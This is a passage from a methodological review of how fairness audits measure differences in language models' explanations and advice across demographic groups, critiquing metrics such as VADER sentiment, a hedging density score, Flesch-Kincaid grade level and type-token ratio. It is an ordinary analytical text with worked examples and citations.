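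*Comparative Analysis of LLMs in Dry Eye Syndrome Healthcare Information* (Wu, Paliath-Pathiyal and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger differences in length. The researchers asked five chatbots for advice as a 62-year-old with painful, dry eyes, stating the patient's race and sex. Grok wrote 542 words for a Hispanic man and 294 for a Hispanic woman, but 266 for a Black man and 442 for a Black woman. Meta AI's answers varied by up to 346 words across the eight patients, and Claude's by only 32. The researchers asked each question once, arguing that real patients don't repeat their questions either. That matches what a patient experiences, but a single answer per patient cannot separate the effect of race or sex from ordinary variation. The reversal between Grok's answers to Hispanic and Black patients suggests that chance played a large part.

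The wording of a prompt may influence length more than a name does. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) rewrote 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two styles, one with features that earlier research associates with women, such as hedges and "we", and one with features associated with men. They report that the first style draws shorter responses, but the difference in word count was significant in only one of 12 combinations of model and document type, GPT-4's emails. Adding men's or women's names had no effect. The length of the request explained from 6.5% (emails) to 33.1% (resignation letters) of the variation in GPT-4's response length.

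*Do LLMs have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?* (2025) used Shannon entropy, rather than the number of reasons, to estimate how much information answers for men and women contained. Entropy is higher when a text uses a wide range of words evenly. Over 50 repeated runs, the entropy of GPT-3.5's job advice differed significantly by gender for 31% of the questions. For three other models, the figure was between 4.7% and 8.5%, but chance alone would produce about 5% at the significance level used.

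The same study asked GPT-4o to judge which of two answers was more informative. It picked a winner in 93 to 100% of cases, usually the answer for the man. This test used a single run, so it could not show whether the preference would persist if the models answered again. GPT-4o also rarely declared a tie, so it may have picked winners between equally informative answers.

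## Sentiment and tone

Two refusals of the same length can differ in tone, for instance if one praises the applicant's record before rejecting them and the other only lists failings. Veldanda measures tone with VADER, a free program that Hutto and Gilbert (2014) introduced for scoring social media posts. VADER gives each text a number from −1 (most negative) to 1 (most positive).

### How VADER scores a text

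VADER uses a list of just over 7,500 words, abbreviations and emoticons. Ten people rated each entry, without the context of a sentence, from −4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive). "Great" has an average rating of 3.1, "good" 1.9, "okay" 0.9 and "horrible" −2.5. Words not on the list count as 0.

A few rules then adjust these values. Hutto and Gilbert worked them out by studying 800 tweets, and Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, show how the version in a popular language-processing library applies them:

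- If a negation such as "not" or "without" comes up to three words before a listed word, VADER multiplies the word's value by −0.74. "Not good" therefore scores −1.41.
- "Very" directly before a word strengthens its value by 0.293, and "slightly" weakens it by the same amount. Capital letters and exclamation marks also add strength.
- The word "but" halves all the values before it and multiplies all the values after it by 1.5.

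VADER adds up the adjusted values to get a sum, S, and converts it into the final score:

score = S / √(S² + 15)

The 2014 paper mentions only that the scores are normalised, but the source code contains the formula. The score never reaches 1 or −1, however large S becomes.

| S | Score |
|---|---|
| −1 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.93 |

Some of the rules suit tweets better than formal prose. The list of negations includes "despite", so "despite good references" scores the same −1.41 as "not good", although the references are good. Explanations of refusals probably contain many phrases like this, because they often acknowledge a strength before explaining the obstacle.

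### Why long explanations get extreme scores

VADER adds up the sentiment scores of the words in a text without dividing by the number of words, so the sum tends to grow with the length of the text. A mildly positive sentence with a sum of 0.5 gets a final score of 0.13, but ten such sentences together have a sum of 5 and score 0.79, and twenty score 0.93. The wording of the longer texts is no warmer, so part of a gap in sentiment scores between groups may come from a difference in the length of their explanations.

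In the program's documentation, vaderSentiment's *About the Scoring* recommends the score for "a given sentence", and *Python Code Example* describes breaking longer texts into sentences first. Hutto and Gilbert also tested VADER on short texts, namely tweets and single sentences from reviews and newspaper editorials. On tweets, its scores had a correlation of 0.881 with the average rating of 20 people, almost as high as the 0.888 for an individual person's ratings. Veldanda does not mention splitting the explanations into sentences, so VADER probably scored each explanation as a whole.

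The formula also makes the score much more sensitive near the middle of the scale than at the ends. Adding one "good" to a text with a sum of 0 raises its score from 0 to 0.44, but adding it to a text with a sum of 10 raises the score only from 0.93 to 0.95.

An explanation that gives both strengths and obstacles can easily score near the middle of the scale, where changing a single word may change whether it counts as positive or negative. If the strengths in the first half add up to 6 and the obstacles in the second half to −5, joining the halves with "however" makes S 1 and the score 0.25. Joining them with "but" reduces the strengths to 3 and increases the obstacles to −7.5, so S is −4.5 and the score is −0.76. Few readers would notice a difference in tone, yet the scores are more than one point apart on a scale two points wide.

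This could explain why the mean absolute gap in sentiment in Veldanda's results was 0.364 but the median was only 0.078. As with length, the half of the prompt pairs with the larger gaps must have had a much higher average, here at least 0.65. In many pairs, both explanations may have been so close to the same end of the scale that even real differences in wording barely changed the score. In a minority, one explanation may have scored positive and the other negative.

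This would fit the figures. If eight pairs in ten had a gap of 0.078, and each of the other two had one score of 0.75 and one of −0.75, the median gap would be 0.078 and the mean 0.362. The standard deviation would be about 0.57, close to the 0.54 implied by Veldanda's effect size (the mean gap divided by its standard deviation). Other patterns could produce the same numbers, and Veldanda does not report how many pairs changed sign. The average signed gap was no more than 0.04 for any demographic axis, as we would expect if sign changes happened about equally often in both directions.

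Averaging the scores of the individual sentences would remove most of the effect of length. Reporting S alongside the final score would show whether a gap of 1.5 came from many differences in wording or from only one or two words.

### Technical words with everyday values

Each word on VADER's list has one sentiment value, whatever it means in context. Hutto and Gilbert mention this problem when discussing other methods, giving the example of "catch", which is negative when a contract has a catch but neutral when a fisherman sells his catch. The people who rated VADER's words saw them without context, so their ratings reflect each word's most familiar meaning.

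Words in professional writing often differ in meaning from their everyday use. "Risk" sounds like a warning, but a credit explanation may use it in "risk assessment" or "low risk". If a word list gave "risk" a value of −1, an approval letter that used the word five times in neutral phrases would lose 5 points from its sum, enough to take an otherwise neutral text to a score of −0.79. Most people take "acute" to mean severe, but a triage nurse uses it for any illness that has come on suddenly, which can be as minor as a cold. An "aggravating" factor in sentencing makes an offence more serious, while in ordinary conversation the word means annoying. Some medical terms even have the opposite tone to their everyday use, such as a "positive" test result, which is usually bad news for the patient.

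"Acute" and "aggravating" are both on Veldanda's lists of professional terms. If a word on those lists also has a negative value in VADER, a model that uses it more often for one group will produce gaps in both domain-term density and sentiment, even though only the terminology differs. Veldanda acknowledges that VADER has known limitations on specialised and clinical text. The largest average sentiment gap for any combination of model and decision was 0.667, for GPT-OSS 120B's explanations of credit decisions. It would help to know how much of that gap came from words like "risk".

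### An early test with ChatGPT

Researchers had scored the sentiment of medical text written by language models well before Veldanda. In *Assessing Racial and Ethnic Bias in Text Generation for Healthcare-Related Tasks* (2023), Hanna, Wakene and colleagues ran an earlier version of their test of HIV discharge instructions using only ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5. They changed only the race or ethnicity in the patient's data (African American, Asian, Hispanic White or non-Hispanic White).

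TextBlob, another general-purpose sentiment tool, scored the 400 texts for polarity on the same scale as VADER, from −1 to 1. The average was 0.15 for Hispanic White patients and 0.14 for the other three groups. Subjectivity, which runs from 0 (objective) to 1 (subjective), averaged 0.46 for every group. Reading ease did not differ significantly either (p = 0.18). Overall word frequencies did differ between the groups, but the ten most common words looked much the same.

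Hanna and colleagues added GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Llama 3 70B in 2025 and again found no significant difference on any of these three measures. By contrast, *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* found differences in the sentiment of career advice.

These two null results are now mostly of historical interest, because much newer models have replaced the four models tested. The statistical tests were also weaker than they could have been, because they treated the four patient groups as unrelated even though all four consisted of the same 100 patients. Differences between the patients' illnesses then count as random variation and can hide a small effect of race. Comparing the four versions of each patient's instructions directly would have avoided this.

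Stating the patient's race outright may also have mattered. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) suggest that a model may respond more guardedly to an explicit label than to a name. But when they tested both on recent models, they found no reliable racial difference in pain ratings with either.

### Testing the sentiment tool for bias

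A sentiment tool can score the same sentence differently for men and women. Suppose it gives "He needs help with washing" a score of 0.40 and "She needs help with washing" a score of 0.45. If a language model wrote the same things about men and women, this tool would still score the texts about women as more positive.

Rickman began his study of care records by creating comparable male and female versions of his source texts. These were social workers' descriptions of older people's needs, written between 2010 and 2020 for a London local authority. He left out records involving domestic violence and those that would not make sense with the gender changed, such as records mentioning a mastectomy. He then used Llama 3 to rewrite each remaining record for the other gender. He kept a pair only if both versions had the same number of sentences and corresponding sentences had the same number of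 words, apart from gendered words such as "man" and "woman".

He then ran three sentiment tools on these source texts, before any model had summarised them. All three are small language models trained to score text. Since the two versions of each record differed only in gender, a fair tool should have given them the same score on average. A tool based on DistilBERT gave significantly different scores, so Rickman rejected it. He used the other two, which showed no significant difference. One was SiEBERT, which labels each sentence positive or negative and was trained mainly on reviews and social media posts. The other was Regard, which was designed to detect demographic bias.

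Passing this test does not show that a tool measures tone well. SiEBERT and Regard scores for the summaries had a correlation of only 0.09, so the two tools barely agreed on which summaries were positive. Longer summaries scored as more positive on Regard but more negative on SiEBERT, so auditors using different tools could have drawn opposite conclusions about length.

Veldanda does not report a similar test for VADER. A word list is less likely than a trained model to have absorbed associations with "he" and "she", but it can score a name as an ordinary word, which matters when the demographic signal is a name. VADER ignores capital letters when it looks up a word, so if its list includes "joy", "grace" or "hope", every mention of an applicant with that name makes the explanation's score more positive. A quick check is to swap the names in one explanation and see whether the score changes.

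### When the more positive text is the worse one

Rickman had four models summarise the 617 pairs of records: BART and T5, from 2019, and Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, from 2024. Each model used six length settings, which produced 29,616 summaries in total. The table gives the average score for women minus the average score for men. Both tools use a scale from 0 to 1, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

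| Model | Regard | SiEBERT |
|---|---|---|
| BART | −0.0036 | 0.0094* |
| T5 | −0.0049* | −0.0100* |
| Llama 3 | −0.0021 | −0.0055 |
| Gemma | 0.0069* | 0.0420* |

Rickman found no significant gender difference for Llama 3, in sentiment or in any other comparison. Gemma's summaries were more positive about women on both sentiment tools, but the differences were small. On SiEBERT, the difference was equivalent to roughly four more positive sentences in every hundred. Removing the length limit, instead of setting it at 50 tokens, changed the SiEBERT score by 0.084, twice as much as changing the gender did in Gemma's summaries.

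Rickman's word counts suggest that Gemma treated women worse than men, although the sentiment scores alone suggest it treated them slightly better. Gemma used about 5% more physical health terms and 8% more mental health terms in its summaries about men. It used "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women, often in the phrase "complex medical history", and "unable" 373 times for men and 276 for women. It used "despite" more often for women (753 times, compared with 478 for men), typically in sentences about how well a woman managed with her impairments.

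The summaries of women's records also contained more filler. The word "text" appeared 5,042 times for women and 2,726 times for men, because Gemma's summaries for women often began with a statement that the text described the woman's needs, while those for men stated the needs directly. In one pair, the man's summary described a hospital stay after a fall and treatment for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19". The woman's summary mentioned the fall and "subsequent health complications".

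Gemma's summaries were more positive about women at least partly because they left out some of the women's illnesses. Gemma might also have invented illnesses for men, but that cannot explain much of the difference. Rickman checked whether any of 54 medical terms appeared in a summary but not in the original record, and found only 18 cases across all the models, 11 about women and 7 about men.

That is a real disadvantage for someone who needs care, and the opposite of what the sentiment score suggests. Local authorities allocate care according to need, so a social worker with many cases may reasonably put the person with delirium and a chest infection ahead of the person with "complications". Rickman did not test whether the differences would change readers' decisions, and an in-person assessment might correct a bland summary.

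Differences in tone can affect men too. T5's summaries were slightly more positive about men, and in one pair it wrote "He is fine" where the woman's version described her as dishevelled and in dirty clothes. A social worker who read only the man's more flattering summary would miss a possible sign of self-neglect. Rickman chose this pair because the two versions differed so much, so it is not typical of T5's output.

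Averages can also obscure rare but damaging sentences. BART described women's decisions as "unwise" 12 times and men's 5 times, too few for the difference to be statistically significant. Rickman points out that even one such remark, if the same record about a man would not have produced it, could influence how a care professional treats a woman.

Veldanda counts lower sentiment as a disadvantage when comparing groups. This is right for a gratuitously harsh refusal, but an explanation has to use negative words to name an obstacle, and Rickman's results show how a text can become more positive by omitting them. A letter that tells an applicant her debts are too high and her credit history too short would probably score lower than one that thanks her warmly and wishes her well, although only the first tells her what to fix. To interpret a gap in sentiment, an auditor therefore needs to check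 which words produced it, either by counting terms, as Rickman did, or by reading the pairs with the largest gaps.

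## Hedging

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens the writer's commitment to a claim, such as "might" in "the applicant might struggle to repay". *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives* (Paige, Soubki and colleagues, 2024) describes several kinds. Some make a description less exact ("sort of"), some signal doubt ("I think") and some attribute the claim to another person ("according to her estimates"). People also hedge to soften criticism. The writer of a hedged refusal may therefore doubt the reasons for it, or may be sure of them and want to sound polite.

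### How the score works

Veldanda measures hedging with the Hedging Density Score (HDS), a weighted count of uncertainty phrases divided by the number of words:

HDS = (3 × n₃ + 2 × n₂ + 1 × n₁) / number of words

Here, n₃, n₂ and n₁ are the numbers of phrases in the text with weights of 3, 2 and 1. The list contains 30 phrases.

| Weight | Phrases on the list | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | "unclear", "debatable", "insufficient", "cannot determine" |
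| 2 | 11 | "might", "could", "appears to", "may suggest" |
| 1 | 10 | "may", "often", "typically", "can be" |

In the loan example, explanation A contains one listed phrase, the "could" in "A lower balance could improve a future application", and scores 2/24, or 0.083. In explanation B, the credit history "appears to be insufficient" and high utilization "may suggest" a risk. B gets 2 points for "appears to", 3 for "insufficient" and 2 for "may suggest", so it scores 7/21, or 0.333, four times A's score.

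B's score could also be 8/21, or 0.381, if a program counts "may" twice, because the list includes both "may" and "may suggest". Similarly, "it seems to" could score 4 points instead of 2 because it contains both "it seems" and "seems to".

### Reasons that look like hedges

"Insufficient" has the highest weight on the list, but explanation B uses it to state the reason for the refusal, a credit history that is too short, and not to express doubt. Without the word, B scores 4/21, or 0.190. "The applicant has insufficient experience" scores 0.6 and "The applicant lacks experience" scores 0, although the two sentences mean the same thing.

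Several other phrases on the list often appear in plain statements of fact. The score would rise for "the applicant could not provide proof of income", which describes something that happened; "the applicant often paid late", which is a direct criticism; and "this decision can be appealed", which states a right.

False matches like these matter more when they are more common in one explanation of a prompt pair than in the other. For example, an explanation that describes three shortfalls as "insufficient" gets 9 points for them, while a vague refusal gets none, so the applicant who was given clearer reasons would appear to have received the more uncertain explanation.

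The result also depends on how the program searches for the phrases, which Veldanda does not describe. The detailed refusal in the paper's opening example describes the applicant's leadership experience as "not clearly evidenced". A program that searches for strings of letters would find "not clear" there and add 3 points, but one that matches whole words would add none. A string search would also find "may" in "maybe", "usually" in "unusually" and "tend to" in "intend to".

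The curt refusal in the same example scores 0 with either method. It says the candidate "does not appear to" meet the requirements, which is a hedge, but the list has only "appears to" and "would appear". For the same reason, "the record suggests" scores 2 and "the records suggest" scores 0. The list also leaves out "probably", "likely" and "I think", three of the most common ways to express doubt in English.

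### One extra "may" in a hundred words

The mean absolute gap in HDS across Veldanda's 400 prompt pairs was 0.0096, equivalent to about one extra "may" per 100 words. The median was 0.0059, or about one extra "may" per 170 words. Because "might" has twice the weight of "may", replacing one "may" with "might" in a 100-word explanation would change the score by 0.01, about as much as the mean gap. Few readers would notice that substitution, and Veldanda did not test the weights against human judgements.

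Veldanda classifies the hedging gap as a large effect (Cohen's d = 0.810), but this effect size does not show that a reader would notice the gap.

Very short explanations can also produce very large gaps, because HDS divides by the number of words. One "might" adds 0.01 to the score of a 200-word explanation but 0.2 to the score of a ten-word one. The largest average gap for any combination of model and decision was 0.0226, for the hiring explanations of Qwen3 32B, which wrote the one-line dismissals. If one of its 20 hiring pairs contained a ten-word refusal with one "might" and a long explanation with no hedges, that pair alone would contribute 0.01 to the average, nearly half of it.

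Veldanda does not report the direction of any gap in hedging, so the results do not show which group, if any, received more hedged explanations. Even if the direction were known, the gap would be hard to interpret without separating favourable decisions from unfavourable ones. If a model hedges when explaining why it shortlisted a woman, its support for her sounds weaker. Hedging in a rejection makes the criticism sound milder and perhaps easier to contest, but it may also leave her less sure what to improve.

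### Career advice for eight kinds of user

*Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* does report the direction of a difference in hedging. The researchers used 30 prompts to ask an early-2024 version of GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B for career advice. Each prompt began with a statement such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional". The statements covered eight identities, one for each combination of younger or older, male or female, and US-born or immigrant.

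Every answer had to follow a fixed format of recommended actions, example phrases, a common mistake and a short plan, in about 120 to 150 words. The models answered each prompt once for each identity, at a temperature of 0.2. Neither model refused any request.

The researchers counted hedges with a list of 18 markers, including "might", "perhaps" and "it depends". They gave every marker the same weight and matched only whole words and phrases. The table shows the average hedging score for each identity and, in brackets, the number of hedges that score seems to imply over 30 answers.

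| Stated identity | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Older woman, US-born | 0.40 (12) | 0.33 (10) |
| Older woman, immigrant | 0.57 (17) | 0.40 (12) |
| Older man, US-born | 0.43 (13) | 0.20 (6) |
| Older man, immigrant | 0.50 (15) | 0.30 (9) |
| Younger woman, US-born | 0.63 (19) | 0.30 (9) |
| Younger woman, immigrant | 0.57 (17) | 0.43 (13) |
| Younger man, US-born | 0.73 (22) | 0.30 (9) |
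| Younger man, immigrant | 0.77 (23) | 0.23 (7) |

GPT-4 hedged significantly more towards younger US-born men than towards older US-born women (0.73 vs. 0.40, p = 0.012). The difference between younger immigrant men and older US-born women was also significant (p = 0.033). Llama hedged less overall, and none of its differences was significant.

The researchers define these scores as hedges per 100 words, but the numbers look more like hedges per answer. All 16 averages are multiples of 1/30, rounded to two decimal places. Averaging whole-number counts over 30 answers would produce such values, but averaging rates per 100 words would not, because the answers differed in length. The pattern is very unlikely to be a coincidence, since only 30 of the 100 two-decimal values from 0.00 to 0.99 fit it. If this inference from the published figures is right, GPT-4 used 22 hedges in 30 answers to younger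 US-born men and 12 in 30 answers to older US-born women, a difference of one hedge in every three answers.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than the p-values suggest. Eight identities form 28 pairs, and the researchers compared every pair on four measures for each model, for a total of 224 comparisons. If identity had no effect, about 11 of these would still fall below the usual 5% threshold on average, including one or two of GPT-4's 28 hedging comparisons. The researchers did not correct for this and describe their results as exploratory. The simplest correction, multiplying the p-value by 28, the number of hedging comparisons, would raise it from 0.012 to 0.34.

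GPT-4's answers show some sign of a broader age pattern. If the scores are counts, the four younger groups received 81 hedges in total and the four older groups received 57. Llama's answers did not show this pattern, with 38 hedges for younger users and 37 for older ones. A single comparison by age, planned in advance, would have been a better test than 28 comparisons between small groups.

The sentiment result has the same weakness. Llama's answers to older immigrant women had an average VADER score of 0.55, compared with 0.75 for younger immigrant men (p = 0.047). The gap between older immigrant women and younger US-born men was larger (0.55 against 0.79) but not significant (p = 0.070). GPT-4's averages ranged from 0.61 to 0.74, with no significant difference. Average length ranged only from 145.9 to 155.5 words across both models and all identities, as expected when the prompt fixes the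 length.

In this experiment, the identity belonged to the person asking for advice, while a decision explanation often concerns someone else. Stating any identity may also change the answer. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five models medical questions. Answers averaged 188 words for anonymous users and 259 to 268 words for users who introduced themselves as a patient, physician or researcher. All eight groups in *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* stated an identity, so the effect of stating one cannot explain the differences between them. But the experiment had no anonymous prompts for comparison, so we cannot tell whether GPT-4 added hedges for younger men or removed them for older women.

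### Rating certainty instead of counting words

A more careful word list can avoid some of the faults of HDS. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) scores explanations of moral verdicts by subtracting the number of uncertainty words, such as "perhaps", from the number of confidence words, such as "clearly", and dividing by length. Its list includes only words that reliably signalled confidence or doubt in the paper's own texts. This score can distinguish a neutral explanation from an emphatic one, while HDS gives both a 0 if neither contains a phrase on its list.

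A list of hedge words misses doubt expressed in other ways. In *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, Pei and Jurgens (2021) asked trained annotators to rate how certain roughly 1,550 scientific findings sounded. The number of hedges correlated only moderately (0.55) with the ratings. One of the paper's examples, "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship", is plainly uncertain but contains no hedge from the paper's list.

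The effect of a hedge also depended on what it applied to. Findings sounded much less certain when the doubt concerned how probable something was or what people should do, but only slightly less certain when it concerned a number. HDS gives a phrase the same weight wherever it occurs. It assigns 2 points each to the "could" in explanation A, which qualifies advice, and the "may suggest" in explanation B, which qualifies a reason for the refusal.

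Language models can use context to identify hedges, but they need examples or training to do it well. Paige and colleagues tested them on transcripts of people retelling a Roadrunner cartoon, in which "like" can be a hedge or a verb. They scored the models by F1, which is 1 when a model finds every hedge and flags nothing else. GPT-4o scored 0.54 without worked examples and 0.71 with three. BERT, a much smaller and older model, scored 0.91 after training on hand-labelled transcripts. Newer models would probably need less help, and formal explanations contain fewer ambiguous words than casual speech.

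Other researchers use models to rate how confident a whole text sounds. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, trained GPT-4o to do this and compared its scores with ratings from 467 people in the United States. The texts were explanations of why a political claim was true or false, some of which a model had rewritten to sound more or less assertive. The correlation was 0.59 overall, but 0.40 among the moderately assertive texts and only 0.05 among the least assertive ones. This is a problem for fairness audits, because the two explanations in a prompt pair will often differ only slightly in assertiveness, and the auditor needs to detect that difference.

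Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, compared several raters with people's ratings of how much confidence single sentences expressed, on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5's typical error was about 17 points with an established prompt and 14 with a simpler one, compared with 7 for a small model trained for the task. The small model had the advantage of training on other ratings from the same survey. People's ratings are also an imprecise standard, since Tao and colleagues note that someone could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to express either 30% or 70% confidence.

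A judge model may also rely on a ranking of phrases. The rating prompt in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) includes several such rankings, such as "likely" being more assertive than "probable". A fairness audit should also hide the names from the judge, since the judge might react to them as the first model did.

In *Hedging and Non-Affirmation*, Javed, Yanni and colleagues (2025) asked seven models whether people from 205 national and ethnic groups should have various human rights, and counted an answer as hedged if it brought in an opposing view. They used judge models to detect these answers, which word lists would mostly miss because an answer can present an opposing view under a heading such as "Arguments Against" without using any uncertain words. Two judge models had to agree before an answer counted as hedged, and the researchers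 had based the judges' instructions on human ratings of answers with the group's identity removed.

Hedging varied significantly by group in four of the seven models, including GPT-4.1, which Veldanda also tested. The evidence was by far the strongest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which hedged at least once for 28.6% of the groups. But these prompts named the groups outright and sometimes touched on real political disputes, such as who may return to a country. That could explain why hedging varied here, but it would not explain a difference between loan files that use different names.

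Human coders can disagree too. In *Wrong with Confidence*, two of the researchers independently sorted answers into hedged, qualified and assertive, and their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.498, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce). They reread their definitions, scored the answers again and agreed on every one. Auditors who use human ratings therefore need clear definitions and practice rounds first.

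None of these methods shows whether a hedge is justified. Some hedging would be honest in Veldanda's experiment, since the models were explaining decisions they had not made. But models often guess without hedging. Sadi and colleagues gave five models 142 factual questions, both complete and with a key detail missing. The models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers when the detail was missing and 22.3% when the question was complete, a difference that was not significant. More hedges in one applicant's explanation than in another's are therefore weak evidence that the model was less sure of its reasons.

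## Reading difficulty, vocabulary and domain terms

One refusal may be much harder to read than another that gives the same reasons with the same confidence. In the loan example, explanation B uses the word "delinquency", which many borrowers would have to look up, while explanation A mostly uses everyday words. Veldanda measures reading difficulty with the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, variety of vocabulary with the type-token ratio, and professional jargon with domain-term density.

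### Scoring the loan example

grade level = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

type-token ratio = distinct words / all words

domain-term density = listed professional terms / all words

The grade level estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs to understand the text, so 12 corresponds to the last year of high school. The type-token ratio is the number of distinct words (types) divided by the total number of words (tokens). Three uses of "the" count as three tokens but one type.

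Domain-term density relies on a list of about 25 terms for each field.

| Field | Examples from the list |
|---|---|
| Hiring | "experience", "leadership", "proficiency", "stakeholder" |
| Medical triage | "triage", "prognosis", "comorbidity", "hemodynamic" |
| Credit | "debt-to-income", "collateral", "delinquency", "utilization" |
| Legal judgment | "recidivism", "mitigating", "culpability", "parole" |

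Explanation B scores higher than explanation A on all three metrics.

| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 3 | 2 |
| Words | 24 | 21 |
| Syllables | 45 | 42 |
| Grade level | 9.7 | 12.1 |
| Distinct words | 19 | 20 |
| Type-token ratio | 0.792 | 0.952 |
| Listed terms | 1 | 2 |
| Domain-term density | 0.042 | 0.095 |

A program that splits "debt-to-income" into three words lowers A's reading grade from 9.7 to 8.2 and misses the only listed term in A.

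Across Veldanda's 400 prompt pairs, the mean absolute gap in reading grade level was 2.03 grades, and the median was 1.29. Adding about five words to every sentence, or 17 syllables to every 100 words, would raise the grade by two. The mean gap in type-token ratio was 0.045, or nine distinct words in a 200-word text. The mean gap in domain-term density was 0.0114, or about one term per 100 words.

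### A formula for Navy manuals

The grade-level formula comes from the United States Navy. In *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975) gave 531 enlisted personnel a standard reading test, then asked them to fill in the gaps in training manual passages with every fifth word removed. A passage's measured grade was the reading level at which half the readers filled at least 35% of the gaps correctly. The researchers chose the weights for sentence length and word length that best predicted these grades across 18 passages.

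The new formula came within one grade of the measured level for only 5 of the 18 passages, although the researchers describe readability formulas as accurate to within one grade. Its average error was 2.1 grades, about the same as Veldanda's average gap, even though the researchers had used these same passages to build it. For a passage about rope with a measured grade of 16.1, the formula gave 11.8.

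Two explanations of the same decision cover the same subject, so some of these errors should cancel out when an auditor compares them. Still, a gap of two grade levels is weak evidence that readers would find one text harder than the other.

Later tests of such formulas have produced conflicting results. *The readability of general practice websites* cites correlations above 0.9 between Flesch scores and comprehension tests. In Kincaid and colleagues' data, the correlation for a close variant of the formula was about 0.75. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) used adults' eye movements to measure how easily they read English texts. Traditional formulas, commercial systems and language models all predicted reading ease poorly, for both native speakers and second-language readers. People can read a text slowly and still understand it,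 which may explain part of the conflict.

### Full stops and bullet points

The grade level depends heavily on how a program splits the text into sentences. If it counts two sentences instead of four in a 60-word explanation, the average sentence length rises from 15 words to 30 and the grade level rises by 5.85, even though the wording is the same.

Tanprasert and Kauchak (2021), in *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric*, inserted a full stop at a random place in every sentence of news text that a program had simplified. The average Flesch-Kincaid grade fell from 5.02 to 1.42, although the broken sentences would be no easier to read.

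A list can have the same effect. Suppose two 200-word explanations each contain nine ordinary sentences and a five-item list, but only one puts a full stop after each item. A program might count 14 sentences in that one and 10 in the other. Their reading grades would differ by 2.2, slightly more than Veldanda's average gap. Veldanda does not describe how the software handled lists.

There is no standard way to handle bullet points when scoring readability. The editing tool in *Multiple Automated Health Literacy Assessments of Written Health Information* counts a bullet point as a sentence even without a full stop, but by default it ignores bullet points and headings of fewer than four words. Two recent studies of chatbots' medical answers also differed. *Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia* removed the bullets before scoring, while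 *Benchmarking public large language model responses to patient-facing varicose veins questions* kept them.

In *Comparison of Readability Scores for Written Health Information Across Formulas*, researchers ran ten health texts through eight readability calculators. Scores for the same text and formula differed by up to 12.9 grades. Preparing the texts first narrowed the range to 2.1 grades for most of the scores, but for half of the texts this meant leaving out more than a fifth of the content.

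Using one program throughout an audit avoids differences between readability calculators, but the scores can still be misleading if the model writes a list for one applicant and paragraphs for the other. Examining the formula's components, as Tanprasert and Kauchak suggest, would help. Formatting mainly affects words per sentence, so a gap in syllables per word is more likely to reflect a real difference in vocabulary.

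### Why short texts seem to have a rich vocabulary

The type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, tends to fall as a text grows, because a longer text has to reuse words such as "the" and "is". The curt refusal in Veldanda's opening example has ten words, all different, so its ratio is 1, the highest possible. The ratio is high because the text is too short to repeat anything, not because its vocabulary is rich.

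Length also explains part of the gap between explanations A and B. The first 21 words of A, which match B's length, include 18 distinct words, a ratio of 0.857 compared with 0.792 for the whole of A. Comparing equal lengths reduces the gap from 0.161 to 0.095.

Veldanda's largest average gaps in length and in type-token ratio both came from Qwen3 32B's explanations of triage decisions. An auditor who counted these as two findings could be counting one difference twice.

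A moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR) corrects for length. The program calculates the ratio for words 1 to 50, then for words 2 to 51, and so on to the end of the text, and averages the results:

MATTR = (TTR₁ + TTR₂ + … + TTR_W) / W

Here, TTR₁ is the ratio in the first window of 50 words, and W is the number of windows. Every window has the same number of words, so a long text no longer scores lower just because it is long. *Is Trump's Vocabulary Poor?* (2026) recommends this method for texts of different lengths.

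Another option, the Measure of Textual Lexical Diversity (MTLD), is the average number of words before the ratio falls to 0.72. MTLD is unstable for very short texts, so *PSI-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots that play patients with depression, applies it only to conversations in which the patient uses at least 100 words. Neither method would give a useful score for Qwen3's one-line dismissals, so an auditor would have to report those separately.

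A higher ratio does not make an explanation better, even with this correction. A writer who refers to the same loan as "debt", "liabilities" and "obligations" raises the ratio but may make the applicant wonder whether they are three different things.

### What a short list of terms misses

Domain-term density distinguishes the two refusals in Veldanda's opening example. The detailed refusal uses "leadership", "experience" and "cross-functional", all on the hiring list, while the curt one uses none of the terms the paper gives as examples.

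A list of 25 terms leaves out many ways of saying the same thing. If explanation B said "missed payments" instead of "delinquency", it would have one listed term instead of two, and its grade level would fall from 12.1 to 10.7. A single word choice can therefore create a gap on both metrics.

Uninformative jargon also scores high on this metric. "The applicant's creditworthiness does not satisfy our underwriting standards" has two listed terms in nine words, for a density of 0.222. "The applicant has used $9,500 of a $10,000 credit limit" scores 0, although it is far more useful to someone who wants to know what went wrong.

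The lists also differ in how technical they are. "Experience" would appear in almost any hiring explanation, but "hemodynamic" (relating to blood flow) would appear in very few triage explanations. A gap of 0.01 can therefore mean something different in each field.

Veldanda treats lower density as a disadvantage and notes that a lower grade level may indicate oversimplification. On this reading, an applicant whose letter said "missed payments" would be worse off on both metrics than one whose letter said "delinquency".

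### Simpler answers to questions in dialect

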